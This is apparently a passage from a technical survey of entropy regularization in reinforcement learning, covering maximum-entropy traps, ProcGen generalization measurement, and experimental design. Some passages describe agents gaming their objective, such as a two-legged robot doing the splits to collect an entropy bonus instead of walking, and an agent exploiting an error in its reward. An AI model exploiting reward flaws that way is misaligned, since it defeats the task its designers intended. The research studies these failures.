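Zhang and colleagues prove that traps can be arbitrarily harmful in tasks with continuous actions. For any task and any state s, they insert a new state before each state that can follow s. In each new state, one range of actions continues as before and another ends the episode. By adjusting the widths of these ranges and the reward for ending the episode, they can give each new state any soft value. They can therefore make the maximum-entropy policy at s follow any distribution they choose, without changing which policy is best for reward alone.

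If they do this at every state, the maximum-entropy policy earns only as much as the worst policy in the original task, while the best policy still earns as much as before. The theorem shows that such tasks exist, but not how common they are.

When the number of actions is finite, the reward lost by also maximizing entropy is limited. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) gives a short proof. By definition, the maximum-entropy policy does at least as well as the reward-maximizing policy on reward plus weighted entropy, so the reward it gives up can't exceed the weighted entropy it gains. That gain is at most α ln N per step, where α is the temperature and N is the number of actions. With 15 actions and a temperature of 0.01, the loss is at most 0.027 per step, or 2.7 over 100 steps. Continuous actions have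 no such limit, because a precise enough policy can have arbitrarily low entropy.

### Vehicles, quadrotors and quadrupeds

Zhang and colleagues looked for traps in three realistic simulations: a car following a curved track at speed, a quadrotor following a straight path, and a four-legged robot learning to walk. Soft actor-critic did worse than PPO in all three. It learned to fly the quadrotor in a simplified version where it controlled only thrust and pitch, but failed when it had to control all four rotors independently.

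At one moment when the car was about to leave the track, soft actor-critic steered it farther away. A second value network, trained on the same data but without entropy, gave its highest values to a small set of actions that braked and steered back, as PPO did. The agent had therefore collected enough data to find the right action, but the entropy term kept the agent from finding it.

To test this explanation, they built a version of soft actor-critic that compares the two value networks in each state. When the networks disagree strongly about the available actions, the agent learns from the one without entropy. The table gives mean returns and standard deviations for this version and two others. Soft actor-critic already did well on Hopper, a task with a one-legged robot.

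| Method | Car | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed temperature of 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| Temperature tuned to an entropy target | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| Entropy adapted to each state | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

The standard entropy minimum (second row) improved the car's return over a fixed temperature but lowered the quadrotor's, and it still did not beat PPO on the hard tasks. Adapting entropy to each state gave the best soft actor-critic results for both vehicles, although the car's results varied widely. It also improved soft Q-learning, another maximum-entropy method, on both vehicles. These improvements are better evidence against entropy than the comparison with PPO, which differs from soft actor-critic in many other ways. Zhang and colleagues don't propose the adaptation as a practical algorithm, because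 comparing the two networks properly is unrealistic when there are many action dimensions.

The same distortion can be useful during training. When the agent had to go around a wall, PPO got stuck in front of it, while entropy drew soft actor-critic toward the ends of the wall and past it. All of these experiments tested agents on their training tasks, so they show how entropy affects learning but not whether it helps in new situations.

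### Agents that avoid finishing

An agent that receives an entropy bonus at every step also has a reason to prolong the episode. Yu and colleagues demonstrate this with a row of five positions. The agent starts at the left end, loses 0.05 in reward per step and finishes when it reaches the right end. At a temperature of 0.2, moving randomly adds an entropy bonus of about 0.14 per step, so the agent gains a net 0.09 for each step it delays finishing. With the temperature fixed, soft actor-critic made almost no progress. When the temperature could fall during training, the agent learned the task, but slowly.

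A simulated two-legged robot learned a similar strategy. It was supposed to walk to a distant target, and falling would end the episode. Instead of walking, it did the splits and stayed on the ground, collecting the entropy bonus until time ran out. It was still doing this after 2 million training steps, long after the bonus had become very small.

In another set of tasks, a robot had to reach goals while breaking a safety rule no more than once every 2,000 steps. On the tasks that involved pushing an object, soft actor-critic still exceeded this limit at the end of training. Two variants stayed within the limit on all six tasks. One shifted the entropy bonus so that it averaged zero, and the other left future entropy out of the value estimates. Yu and colleagues suggest that the changing size of the bonus had made soft actor-critic's value estimates unstable.

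The variant without future entropy still rewards randomness in the current choice, like the simpler bonus common in game-playing agents. At a temperature of 1, it would choose the good state in Zhang and colleagues' problem 88% of the time, because it assigns the two states values of 1 and −1. It may also keep much of the robustness. In a version of Eysenbach and Levine's navigation test with the L-shaped obstacle, the variant's average return was 9.68, compared with 9.46 for ordinary soft actor-critic. Yu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, but it suggests that developers can avoid rewarding future entropy without giving up robustness. The bonus for randomness in the current choice still causes mistakes in the current state.

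### Too much regularization

Even without traps, a bonus that is slightly too large can outweigh the reward. Suppose one of 15 actions is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. The agent chooses the best action 99.9% of the time at a temperature of 0.1 and 91% of the time at 0.2, but only 35% of the time at 0.5. The drop is steep because the probabilities of the 14 other actions add up. Once the temperature exceeds 1/ln 14, or about 0.38, the agent chooses the best action less than half the time.

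The problem is worse early in training, when the agent can barely tell good actions from bad. At a temperature of 0.2, if it estimates the advantage of the best action at 0.1 instead of 1, it takes that action only about 10% of the time, so it gathers little evidence to correct the estimate.

In *Parseval Regularization for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Cherif and colleagues (2024) tested several sizes of entropy bonus on Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a door or sliding a plate. Each agent trained on ten tasks in sequence, with a million steps on each. Some entropy regularization helped, but performance was "markedly worse" with a large coefficient. In the appendix that reports these results, they also write that entropy regularization had no significant direct benefit, so any gain was probably small. Their main Meta-World agents used no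 entropy bonus.

They also found that agents with higher policy entropy tended to perform better, but concluded that the link was not entirely causal. Better agents may reach more unfamiliar states, where they are still uncertain and act more randomly. In that case, high entropy would be a side effect of good performance, and forcing a weak agent to be more random would not make it better. *Complexity-Regularized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) also describes the usefulness of PPO's entropy bonus as disputed, objecting that the bonus pushes the policy toward uniform choice whether or not the agent needs to explore.

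### Tuning the temperature and keeping the guarantee

Defenders of entropy can reply that these failures come from poor tuning. With two actions worth 1 and 0, lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the agent's error rate from 12% to 0.005%. Müller and Cayci prove more generally that, in tasks with finitely many states and actions, the lost reward shrinks exponentially as the temperature approaches zero, at a rate set by the smallest gap between a best action and a worse one. Developers can also vary the temperature by state or, as in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), reward randomness only among reasonable choices.

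This defends entropy well as a training aid, but less well as a safety measure. Developers who choose the temperature that gives the highest return no longer enforce a minimum entropy. Some algorithms, such as the one in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026), also lower the entropy target during training, so only the final target can constrain the finished agent. Even that target may have no effect. In *Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2021), agents playing the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man had a target of 0.022 nats, 1% of the maximum. Their entropy never fell that low, so the temperature dropped toward zero.

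A fixed minimum on average entropy still constrains the agent, but it lets the agent choose where to be random. In an episode of 500 steps, the agent can satisfy an average of 0.5 nats by choosing uniformly among 15 actions for 93 steps and acting deterministically for the other 407. This freedom does little harm if the minimum is meant to keep the agent away from cliffs, but it is a serious weakness if the minimum is meant to limit the optimization of a flawed reward. An agent that finds an error in its reward will rate one action far above the others in the states where the error applies, and an average minimum lets it act deterministically in those states.

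The constraint may also apply to something other than the agent's actual behavior. In *SAFTER* (2026), a safety filter corrects a robot's proposed commands before the robot carries them out, but the training method measures entropy on the proposals. Different proposals can lead to the same corrected command, so the robot's behavior may be less random than the measured entropy suggests.

If developers can identify from a safety case the states where randomness matters, they can set a minimum entropy in those states only. They must then either accept the mistakes this minimum forces or confirm that each of those states has enough good actions to avoid them.

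### Warning signs

Developers can estimate much of the harm in advance from an agent trained without a constraint. ProcGen's games respond deterministically, so a developer can replay an episode up to a chosen step, force each of the 15 actions in turn and let the agent continue normally. If most of the forced actions lose a lot of reward that the agent never recovers, its errors at that step are irreversible.

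The same test shows how narrow the set of good actions is. If at least two actions do equally well at nearly every step, a minimum below 0.69 nats may have little effect on return. If only one does well, the agent must make mistakes or get its entropy elsewhere. For continuous actions, the two-state problem provides a similar check. A trap is likely if the temperature times the logarithm of the ratio of the wide range to the narrow range exceeds the difference in reward.

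The more critical steps a task has, the less randomness the agent can tolerate. If only one action is safe at each step, the highest entropy minimum that keeps the chance of failure below 5% falls from 0.011 nats for 50 steps to 0.0013 nats for 500, which is practically no constraint.

Finally, forced randomness is worthwhile only if the agent is uncertain enough about new levels. If an unconstrained agent scores 9.0 in training and 8.8 on held-out levels, closing the gap would gain only 0.2, so a constraint that lowers training return by 0.5 would probably lower held-out return too. An agent that scores 9.0 in training and 5.0 on held-out levels has much more to gain, but only if it fails by getting stuck and not by dying.

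## How to measure the effect on held-out levels

To find out whether an entropy constraint improves generalization, researchers have to compare return on held-out levels with and without it. The comparison can easily give the wrong answer, because the result depends on how the agents choose actions during the test and on what the entropy measurement includes. Keshari measured both effects in ProcGen.

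### Sampled, greedy and random play

Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 easy-mode levels of eight games for 8 million steps. Training two image-processing networks three times each produced six agents per game, or 48 in all. Each agent played 384 episodes on the training levels and 384 on held-out levels, first sampling its actions and then choosing them greedily. Random play on the same levels was the baseline. The table gives average returns on held-out levels.

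| Game | Sampled | Greedy | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 18.35 | 17.89 | 1.67 |
| FruitBot | 22.89 | 25.79 | −2.66 |
| BigFish | 2.82 | 3.19 | 0.84 |
| CoinRun | 5.72 | 3.57 | 3.28 |
| Miner | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| Dodgeball | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| BossFight | 1.36 | 2.28 | 0.09 |
| Heist | 2.88 | 0.45 | 3.15 |

In Miner, the six agents earned five times the random baseline when they sampled their actions, but with the same weights, all six scored below it when they acted greedily. In FruitBot, all six scored higher when they acted greedily. No fixed correction can therefore convert between sampled and greedy scores.

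The Heist results show why the baseline matters. Agents get a reward of 10 for completing a level and nothing otherwise, so their mean reward gives their completion rate. They completed 29% of held-out levels when they sampled their actions and 5% when they acted greedily. Random play completed 32%, so sampling only brought them back to about chance. Without that baseline, sampling would seem to have made the agents about six times as good.

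The greedy agents may have failed by repeating a move that didn't work, where a random choice would eventually have freed them. Another possible cause is vote splitting. If an agent assigns 45% probability to going left but divides it equally among three equivalent actions, each gets 15%, and the greedy rule picks an upward move with 20%. Keshari tested this by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing. Returns did not recover (0.47 in Miner and 0.08 in Heist). That favors the first explanation but doesn't prove it, because the grouping missed actions that are equivalent only in some states.

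The action rule also changes the generalization gap. In Heist, the gap was 1.54 with sampling and 0.71 with the greedy rule. The greedy gap is the difference between two returns, 1.16 and 0.45, that are both well below random play, so its smaller size doesn't show better generalization.

Three of the games also had runs of 25 million steps. In Heist, the sampled return on training levels was 6.94 in the longer runs, up from 4.42 in the shorter ones. The held-out return was 3.00, still no better than the random baseline of 3.54. The longer runs used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, which cut the number of policy updates from about 1,953 to 381, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training length. But it shows that an agent can improve substantially on its training levels without measurably improving on new ones.

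An agent can beat random play without responding to the level. In Dodgeball, the sampled agents scored 1.09, clearly above the random baseline of 0.47. But Cobbe and colleagues set the bottom of their scale for this game at 1.5, based on an agent trained without seeing the screen. Adding a second baseline of this kind would show whether an agent responds to the level.

These results have other limits. Keshari used a single algorithm and six agents per game, too few to establish that BigFish and BossFight agents beat random play. Training was short, and the agents' average held-out score was only 0.19 on a scale where 0 is roughly the blind agent's score and 1 is near the maximum. Better-trained agents may be more certain of their choices, which would make the two action rules agree more closely. Most importantly, every agent had the same entropy bonus of 0.01, and the study did not test an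 entropy minimum, though it shows how to measure the effect of one.

### What the entropy figure counts

The agents' policy entropy ranged from 1.79 nats in StarPilot to 2.57 in Heist, out of a maximum of 2.71. Much of this randomness had no effect on play. The special-action keys, for example, do nothing in most ProcGen games.

To find out which actions were equivalent, Keshari sampled 400 states per game, copied each one and tried every action from the same starting point. Two actions counted as equivalent if they led to the same screen images, rewards and episode endings over five steps. By this test, the 15 actions have only four distinct effects in FruitBot and 11 in StarPilot. Policy entropy then splits into two parts:

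Policy entropy = entropy over distinct effects + average entropy within groups of equivalent actions

Between 32% and 66% of the policy entropy, depending on the game, came from choosing among actions that had the same effect. In Miner, the agents had 2.08 nats of policy entropy but only 0.72 nats over distinct effects. The other 1.37 nats would satisfy a minimum of 1 nat on their own.

An experiment should therefore apply the entropy minimum to distinct effects, or at least report entropy over both actions and effects. Keshari found that CoinRun agents had 0.93 nats of entropy over distinct effects when actions were grouped separately in each state, and 1.52 nats when grouped actions had to be equivalent in every sampled state. Grouping by state is more accurate, since two moves may differ in the open but have the same effect against a wall. Even so, a five-step test can miss later consequences.

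### What existing code measures

Keshari found nine ProcGen projects that sample actions at test time without an explicit choice to do so. Three inherited sampling from a default setting, and six reused the sampling code from training. The other two projects made an explicit choice. UCB-DrAC sets the rule for selecting actions in the code that runs the test, and Impoola makes the rule a configuration option.

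Six of the projects also report test return as a running average collected during training, which mixes several versions of the policy. This would be a particular problem in an entropy experiment, because entropy usually changes during training and the average would not describe any single level of randomness. Keshari audited code rather than published results, and does not claim that any published number is wrong.

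The choice of levels can also change a conclusion. By default, ProcGen draws its test levels from an unseeded generator, so a second test of the same agent uses different levels. Keshari compared the two networks' held-out returns in Heist on three separate draws. The p-values ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, so whether the difference looked real depended on the draw. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the list of levels in advance and using it for every agent.

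Measuring the effect on held-out levels also requires enough episodes. Because the return in Heist is either 0 or 10, 384 episodes of random play give a mean return with a standard error of 0.24. Reducing that to 0.1 would take about 2,200 episodes.

### Choose minimums that bind

A minimum of 0.5 nats over all 15 actions would have had no effect in Keshari's study, because every group of agents had far more entropy than that. Researchers should therefore train an unconstrained agent, measure its entropy over distinct effects, and then test several minimums above that value. Miner's actions have five distinct effects, so this entropy can be at most ln 5 = 1.61 nats. For agents with 0.72 nats, minimums of 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3 would all require more entropy than the agents already have.

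Automatic temperature tuning, the usual way to enforce a minimum entropy, can lower entropy. Kobayashi (2023), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint*, points out that it mostly drives entropy to the specified value, even when entropy starts higher. If the unconstrained agent has a fixed entropy bonus and an entropy of 0.72 nats, an agent tuned to a minimum of 0.5 nats could end up less random than the unconstrained one, and the experiment would then measure the effect of removing randomness.

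Kobayashi's solution adds a learned allowance to the minimum entropy in each state, so that entropy can stay above the minimum. A simpler option is to give every agent the same entropy bonus as the control and let the constraint only increase it.

Default settings are risky too. Kobayashi notes that a version of soft actor-critic for discrete actions sets its entropy target at 98% of the maximum. With 15 actions, that is 2.65 nats, which limits the most likely action to a probability of about 16%, compared with 6.7% under random play. A poor result at that setting would be weak evidence about a minimum of 0.5 or 1 nat.

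Finally, researchers should also measure entropy on the held-out levels, because the constraint applies to states the agent meets in training, and the agent may be more or less random elsewhere. The measurement should cover whole episodes. For StarPilot agents trained for 25 million steps, Keshari found an entropy of 2.15 nats over the first 1,024 test states but 1.58 nats in a sample from all the states visited.

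### Separate training effects from deployment effects

An entropy minimum can change both what the agent learns and how randomly it acts in deployment. Testing every agent twice, once sampling actions from its policy and once always taking the most probable action, helps separate the two effects. A gain that remains without sampling probably comes from training.

But the greedy comparison can mislead when policies are close to random, as Miner shows. A further test avoids this problem by adding randomness to the unconstrained agent only at test time. The tester raises each action's probability to a power below one and rescales, choosing the power so that the agent's entropy matches that of the constrained agent. At a power of 0.5, for example, probabilities of 90% and 10% become 75% and 25%. If all three agents in the comparison sample their actions, the total effect splits exactly:

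Deployment effect = flattened unconstrained return − ordinary unconstrained return

Training effect = constrained return − flattened unconstrained return

Total effect = constrained return − ordinary unconstrained return

If the gain comes entirely from random action choice at deployment, developers could get it by adding randomness to an agent they have already trained. If it comes from training and remains when the agent acts greedily, they could keep the gain without the randomness, but they would lose any safety benefit that depends on that randomness.

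Researchers should also test the unconstrained agent with whichever action rule works best for it. In FruitBot, a constrained agent that samples its actions would have to beat the unconstrained agent's greedy return of 25.79, not its sampled return of 22.89. Researchers should choose the unconstrained agent's rule on separate validation levels, because choosing it on the final test levels would give that agent an unfair advantage.

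### Give the controls equal treatment

Adding a constraint usually means trying several values of a new setting, which gives the constrained agents more chances to do well. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends testing at least the same number of configurations for each method. If researchers try four entropy minimums with five learning rates each, the unconstrained agent should also get 20 configurations. These can include different entropy bonuses, including zero.

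Unequal tuning can reverse a result. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared algorithms that learn from fixed datasets. On 49 datasets, IQL overtook BCQ after both were tuned. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) recommends tuning on several random seeds and testing on different ones. Otherwise, researchers may choose a setting that was merely lucky on the tuning seeds.

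Another set of controls should use ordinary methods for reducing overfitting. If penalizing large network weights raises held-out return as much as an entropy minimum does, the gain doesn't depend on the policy's randomness. *Regularization Matters in Policy Optimization* (2019), a model for this comparison, tested entropy regularization against five alternatives, including weight penalties and dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training. It used four training algorithms and repeated the tests with several sampled hyperparameter settings.

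Researchers also have to decide which version of each agent to test, because performance can rise and fall during training. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) found that on simulated control tasks, either the final policy or the one that scored best in periodic tests could perform much worse than the best policy reached during training. They recommend using a separate validation stage to choose the policy. A generalization experiment therefore needs separate sets of levels for training, for choosing settings and checkpoints, and for the final test.

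The validation levels should also be used to choose among entropy minimums. If four minimums and the control all perform equally well, one of the minimums will score highest four times out of five by chance. Reporting its score on the levels used to choose it would make a useless constraint look helpful.

### Use enough runs and limit the number of tests

Each training run counts as one data point, no matter how many episodes the agent plays afterwards. Researchers can get more from each run by pairing a constrained agent with an unconstrained one that has the same random seed, then analyzing the difference between their returns. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends separate random-number generators for the agent and the environment, so that changing the agent doesn't also change the starting states it sees.

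Suppose these paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.5. The 95% confidence interval is then the average difference plus or minus:

- 1.24 with three pairs
- 0.62 with five pairs
- 0.36 with ten pairs
- 0.23 with twenty pairs

Three pairs could easily miss a loss of 1 point. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, found that intervals narrowed quickly up to five runs and slowly after that, and it used ten. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, concludes that researchers cannot trust bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the observed runs, with fewer than 100 runs per algorithm and environment.

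*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) gives a more optimistic view of ten runs when researchers pool results across many games. On 26 Atari games, confidence intervals for pooled scores were reliable with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. The paper also reanalyzed published ProcGen methods. For several claimed improvements, the newer method had only a 50% to 70% chance of outscoring the older one on a randomly chosen game. Ten runs are therefore a reasonable minimum for an overall result, but a claim about one game may need many more.

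Agarwal and colleagues recommend summarizing pooled results with the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. This limits the influence of outliers, but it could also hide harm caused by an entropy constraint. If a constraint ruined performance in four of ProcGen's 16 games, all of those runs could fall in the lowest quarter and be dropped. Researchers should therefore also report the ordinary mean and each game's result.

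Testing many games separately also raises the risk of false positives. If a constraint has no effect in any of 16 games, and the tests are independent, there is a 56% chance that at least one will show a "significant" effect at the 5% level. Keshari used Holm's correction, which sets a stricter threshold for the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the others. With 16 games, the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.05/16, or about 0.003. Testing four minimums and two action rules in each game would raise the number of tests to 128, so it is better to name one main comparison in advance. A natural choice is the average effect on held-out return, across all games, for the minimum chosen on the validation levels.

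### A shrinking gap without an improvement

These numbers are invented. The unconstrained agent in this game has 0.2 nats of entropy over distinct effects, so all three minimums bind. Every return comes from sampled play unless the column is labeled otherwise. The last column gives the unconstrained agent's held-out return after the tester flattens its policy to match the constrained agent's entropy.

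| Entropy minimum | Training return | Held-out return | Gap | Held-out return, greedy | Held-out return, flattened control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 5.8 | 2.8 | 5.6 | not applicable |
| 0.5 nats | 7.6 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| 1 nat | 6.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| 2 nats | 2.9 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Random baseline | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | not applicable | not applicable |

Reporting only the gap between training and held-out return can hide a loss on new levels. A minimum entropy of 2 nats shrank the gap by 93%, but only because training return fell by 5.7 while held-out return fell by 3.1. Measured from the random baseline, the agent lost 72% of its held-out return.

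The 1-nat minimum is a less obvious case, since the gap falls from 2.8 to 1.0 and the agent still plays fairly well. The total effect on held-out return is 5.2 − 5.8 = −0.6. Adding the same amount of randomness to the unconstrained agent lowers its return by 0.7, and training under the constraint recovers 0.1. With ten pairs of runs and the standard deviation above, the 95% interval for the total effect is about −0.96 to −0.24, so the loss is probably real, but the 0.1 recovery could easily be noise.

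As in Miner, the greedy rule is a poor way to use a nearly random policy, so the greedy results need careful interpretation. At 2 nats, the greedy return falls from 5.6 to 1.2, which suggests that training under the constraint did great damage. But the flattened control does no better than the constrained agent at the same entropy, which suggests that it did not.

At 0.5 nats, the estimated effect is −0.1, with an interval from −0.46 to 0.26. This doesn't establish that the constraint is harmless. To show that, researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a loss they could ignore, then run enough pairs to rule out anything larger.

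This kind of misleading gap also occurs in real experiments. Cobbe and colleagues report that the gap in some ProcGen games is relatively small only because the agents do badly on both sets of levels. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) describes the same pattern in agents that trained on automatically generated levels. Their gaps were small because they did poorly on both the test levels and the reference set of training levels.

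Kirk and colleagues still consider the gap useful for choosing between methods when their test scores are very similar, or when developers care more about predictable performance than about the highest average. On that basis, some developers might accept the 0.5-nat minimum, which cuts the gap by a third with little apparent downside, even though it doesn't raise held-out return.

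## What experiments in procedurally generated games found

The main evidence that extra policy entropy can improve play on new levels is a 2018 experiment with CoinRun, a game that later became part of ProcGen. Later studies mostly tested other kinds of randomness, such as exploration that seeks out unfamiliar states. Some found large gains, but those gains are weak evidence of how an entropy minimum affects generalization.

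### CoinRun with more randomness

In CoinRun, the agent earns its only reward by collecting a coin that is always at the far right of the level, and hitting an obstacle ends the episode. Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents on 500 levels. With the usual entropy bonus of 0.01, the agents solved 99% of those levels but only 80% of held-out ones.

Four standard methods from supervised learning improved the held-out result: L2 regularization (a penalty on large network weights), dropout, batch normalization, and data augmentation, which covered random parts of the screen with colored rectangles. Increasing the entropy bonus helped more than any of these. Random override also helped more than all four, by a similar amount, even though an overridden action can send the player into a saw.

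The direction of this effect is more certain than the ranking. Agents with extra randomness learned more slowly, so Cobbe and colleagues trained them for 512 million steps, versus 256 million for agents with L2 regularization. Some of the advantage over L2 may therefore come from longer training. That doesn't explain why larger bonuses beat smaller ones, because all of those agents trained for 512 million steps. The gains appear only in graphs, with three runs per setting.

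Cobbe and colleagues also did not report the trained agents' entropy or compare sampled with greedy play, so it is unclear how the randomness helped. The agents may have learned better preferences, or random moves may have freed them when they got stuck on new levels.

Cobbe and colleagues had little success combining extra randomness with the other methods, so developers who already use those methods may gain less from an entropy constraint. Cobbe and colleagues also expected extra randomness to help less in games that are already highly random.

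### More levels leave less to gain

How much a regularizer helps depends on how badly the agent overfits. Cobbe and colleagues measured overfitting by training agents with the standard bonus on different numbers of levels, in CoinRun and in a maze game where the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. The table shows the percentage of levels solved.

| Training levels | CoinRun, training | CoinRun, held-out | Mazes, training | Mazes, held-out |
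|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | not tested | not tested |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | not tested | not tested |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | not tested | not tested | 98.6 | 97.7 |

In CoinRun, the gap between training and test performance shrinks from 19 percentage points with 500 training levels to 0.3 points with 16,000. At 16,000 levels, even a perfect regularizer could add almost nothing unless it also improved training performance, and a constraint that lowered training performance by one point would probably do net harm. In the mazes, the gap is still 12 points at 16,000 levels and doesn't fall below one point until about 64,000. The number of levels at which an entropy constraint stops being useful therefore depends on the game.

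A better network also narrows the gap. The results above come from a 15-layer image-processing network. A three-layer network trained on the same 500 CoinRun levels solved only 71% of held-out levels, about 10 points less than the 15-layer network.

CoinRun is also unusually tolerant of random play. *Rogue-Gym* (Kanagawa and Kaneko, 2019) reports that an agent choosing at random between moving right and jumping right completed about 62% of levels. An agent trained on 100 levels did only slightly better, at 67%. Many sequences of moves evidently lead to the coin, which may explain why forced randomness did so little damage.

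### Why random actions might help, and when tuning hides it

Song, Du and Jackson (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Hyperparameters and their Interdependence for RL Generalization*, offer an explanation for why random override and an entropy bonus had similar effects. Consider a single decision where the agent learns from whichever action it actually takes. If ε is the probability of an override, the average update to the policy is:

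ε E_uniform[ r(a) ∇ln π(a) ] + (1 − ε) E_π[ r(a) ∇ln π(a) ]

∇ln π(a) is the change to the network that makes action a more likely, and r(a) is the action's reward. The first term averages over actions chosen uniformly at random, and the second is the ordinary update. If every action earns a similar positive reward, the first term pushes the policy toward uniform choice, much as an entropy bonus does. If some actions earn more than others, it favors those actions.

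To test whether training updates would also help on test levels, they measured the angle between the update that would most improve each agent's return on training levels and the one that would most improve its return on test levels. In CoinRun, overriding 10% of actions reduced this angle, and agents with smaller angles tended to perform better on test levels. This is a correlation, and it did not hold in a synthetic task they built.

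The benefit depended on batch size and on the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. With random actions, fewer batch sizes gave good test results, and the small batches that often help in supervised learning did not help. The best discount factor also changed. When the override was active in both training and testing, more randomness narrowed the range of discount factors that worked well in CoinRun. In mazes, it improved test performance at high discount factors.

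Developers who add an entropy minimum without retuning these settings could therefore see a loss that the constraint itself did not cause.

### Memorization that survives randomness

Random actions disrupt a memorized sequence of moves, but *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) found that agents can also memorize levels in a way that tolerates randomness.

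The agents collected good objects and avoided bad ones in generated mazes, and could earn a reward of at most 2.1. They all sampled their actions and trained with an entropy bonus. On the simplest mazes, agents trained on 10 levels earned 2.1 on those levels and −0.1 on held-out ones. With 1,000 training levels, held-out reward rose to 2.0.

To test memorization directly, Zhang and colleagues randomly switched which objects were good and bad in each training level. The agents had no general rule to learn, so they could do well only by memorizing the levels. Agents trained on 1,000 such levels still scored an average of 2.0 in training and −0.1 on held-out levels.

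The researchers then added two more kinds of randomness during training. With "sticky actions", the game ignored the agent's choice 25% of the time and repeated the agent's previous action. With random starts, the agent began each episode in a different place. Both improved test rewards a little, but the agents could still fit randomized levels almost perfectly. In harder mazes with tunnels, combining the two improved test rewards, but the agents still overfit seriously.

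Recordings of individual episodes suggest why. An agent trained on 10 mazes had learned something like a map of which way to go from each area, instead of a list of moves. When a sticky action displaced it by one cell, it stepped back onto its route. Extra steps also did not reduce the reward in these mazes. An entropy minimum would therefore have had little effect, because the agent could meet it by wandering at random and still earn the full reward.

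Sampling doesn't always free a stuck agent. In one unfamiliar maze, the agent above picked up a nearby object and then stayed in the same corner for the rest of its 200 steps.

These experiments show that an entropy bonus doesn't prevent memorization, but they don't show whether it reduces memorization, because Zhang and colleagues never compared agents with and without the bonus. For each condition, they ran 20 training jobs with bonus weights drawn at random between 0.0001 and 0.05, and reported the runs with the highest training rewards. That selection may have favored the agents that memorized best, including those with weak bonuses.

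### Entropy as a symptom

Kanagawa and Kaneko measured policy entropy in a dungeon game where the player searches rooms and passages for gold and stairs. They trained six versions of PPO on 10 dungeons, all with the same entropy bonus, and tested them on 1,000 others. Only two ended up clearly better than random play, one with L2 regularization and the other with a β-VAE, which learns a compressed description of the screen. The other four beat random play early in training but later fell below it.

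The two successful versions also had the highest policy entropy, while the entropy of the others fell along with their test scores. In one unfamiliar dungeon, an overfitted agent assigned an 85% probability to moving left, away from both the gold and the stairs, and later got stuck in a passage.

Kanagawa and Kaneko conclude from this pattern that agents need to keep their entropy high enough to generalize. But the experiment did not set entropy directly, so high entropy may be a side effect rather than the cause of better generalization, as it may have been in Chung and colleagues' robot-arm tasks. For example, a penalty on large weights makes it harder for a network to produce extreme probabilities, which raises entropy, but the penalty can also reduce overfitting directly.

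Some comparisons also weaken the evidence for a link between entropy and generalization. With 20 or 40 training dungeons, the β-VAE agents had about the same entropy as the L2 agents but much lower test scores. L2 agents trained on 20 dungeons also had about the same entropy as those trained on 40, but the two groups generalized differently. Kanagawa and Kaneko acknowledge that some other factor must be involved. They also measured entropy in the training dungeons, so the figures don't show how randomly the agents acted in the new ones.

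### Exploring when an ensemble disagrees

The largest gains in ProcGen's mazes came from a method that explores systematically. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) based the method on the observation that agents trained to explore overfit less than agents trained to earn rewards. Their exploring agent maximizes state entropy. It earns more at each step if the screen looks different from earlier screens in the same episode, so it tries to visit every part of the level. Its memory helps it avoid places it has already been.

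The generalization gap here is a percentage of the training return. In Maze, after training on 200 levels, the gap was 1.7% for the exploring agent and 38.8% for a reward-seeking agent. The gaps were 8.5% and 27.5% in Jumper, and 4.3% and 13.1% in Miner. The exploring agent had a smaller gap in all of ProcGen's 16 games except Ninja.

The 1.7% figure is probably too favorable. A separate test of ten versions of the exploration reward in Maze gave gaps from 7.7%, for the version used in the final method, to 19.7%. All of these are still well below 38.8%, but the sizes are not directly comparable because the 38.8% gap is in the reward for reaching the goal, while the others are in the reward for visiting new places.

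An agent that only explores does not try to win. Zisselman and colleagues therefore built a combined method called ExpGen:

1. Train one network to explore.
2. Train ten other networks separately to earn the game's reward.
3. On a new level, take the reward-seeking action if enough of the ten networks agree on it.
4. If they disagree, let the exploring network play for a random number of steps, then check again.

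On Maze, ExpGen solved 83% of held-out levels. The previous best method, LEEP, solved 66%. It acts more randomly when the policies in its ensemble disagree. The table gives average returns on held-out levels of several games after training on 200 levels. The trivial score is the bottom of ProcGen's standard scale.

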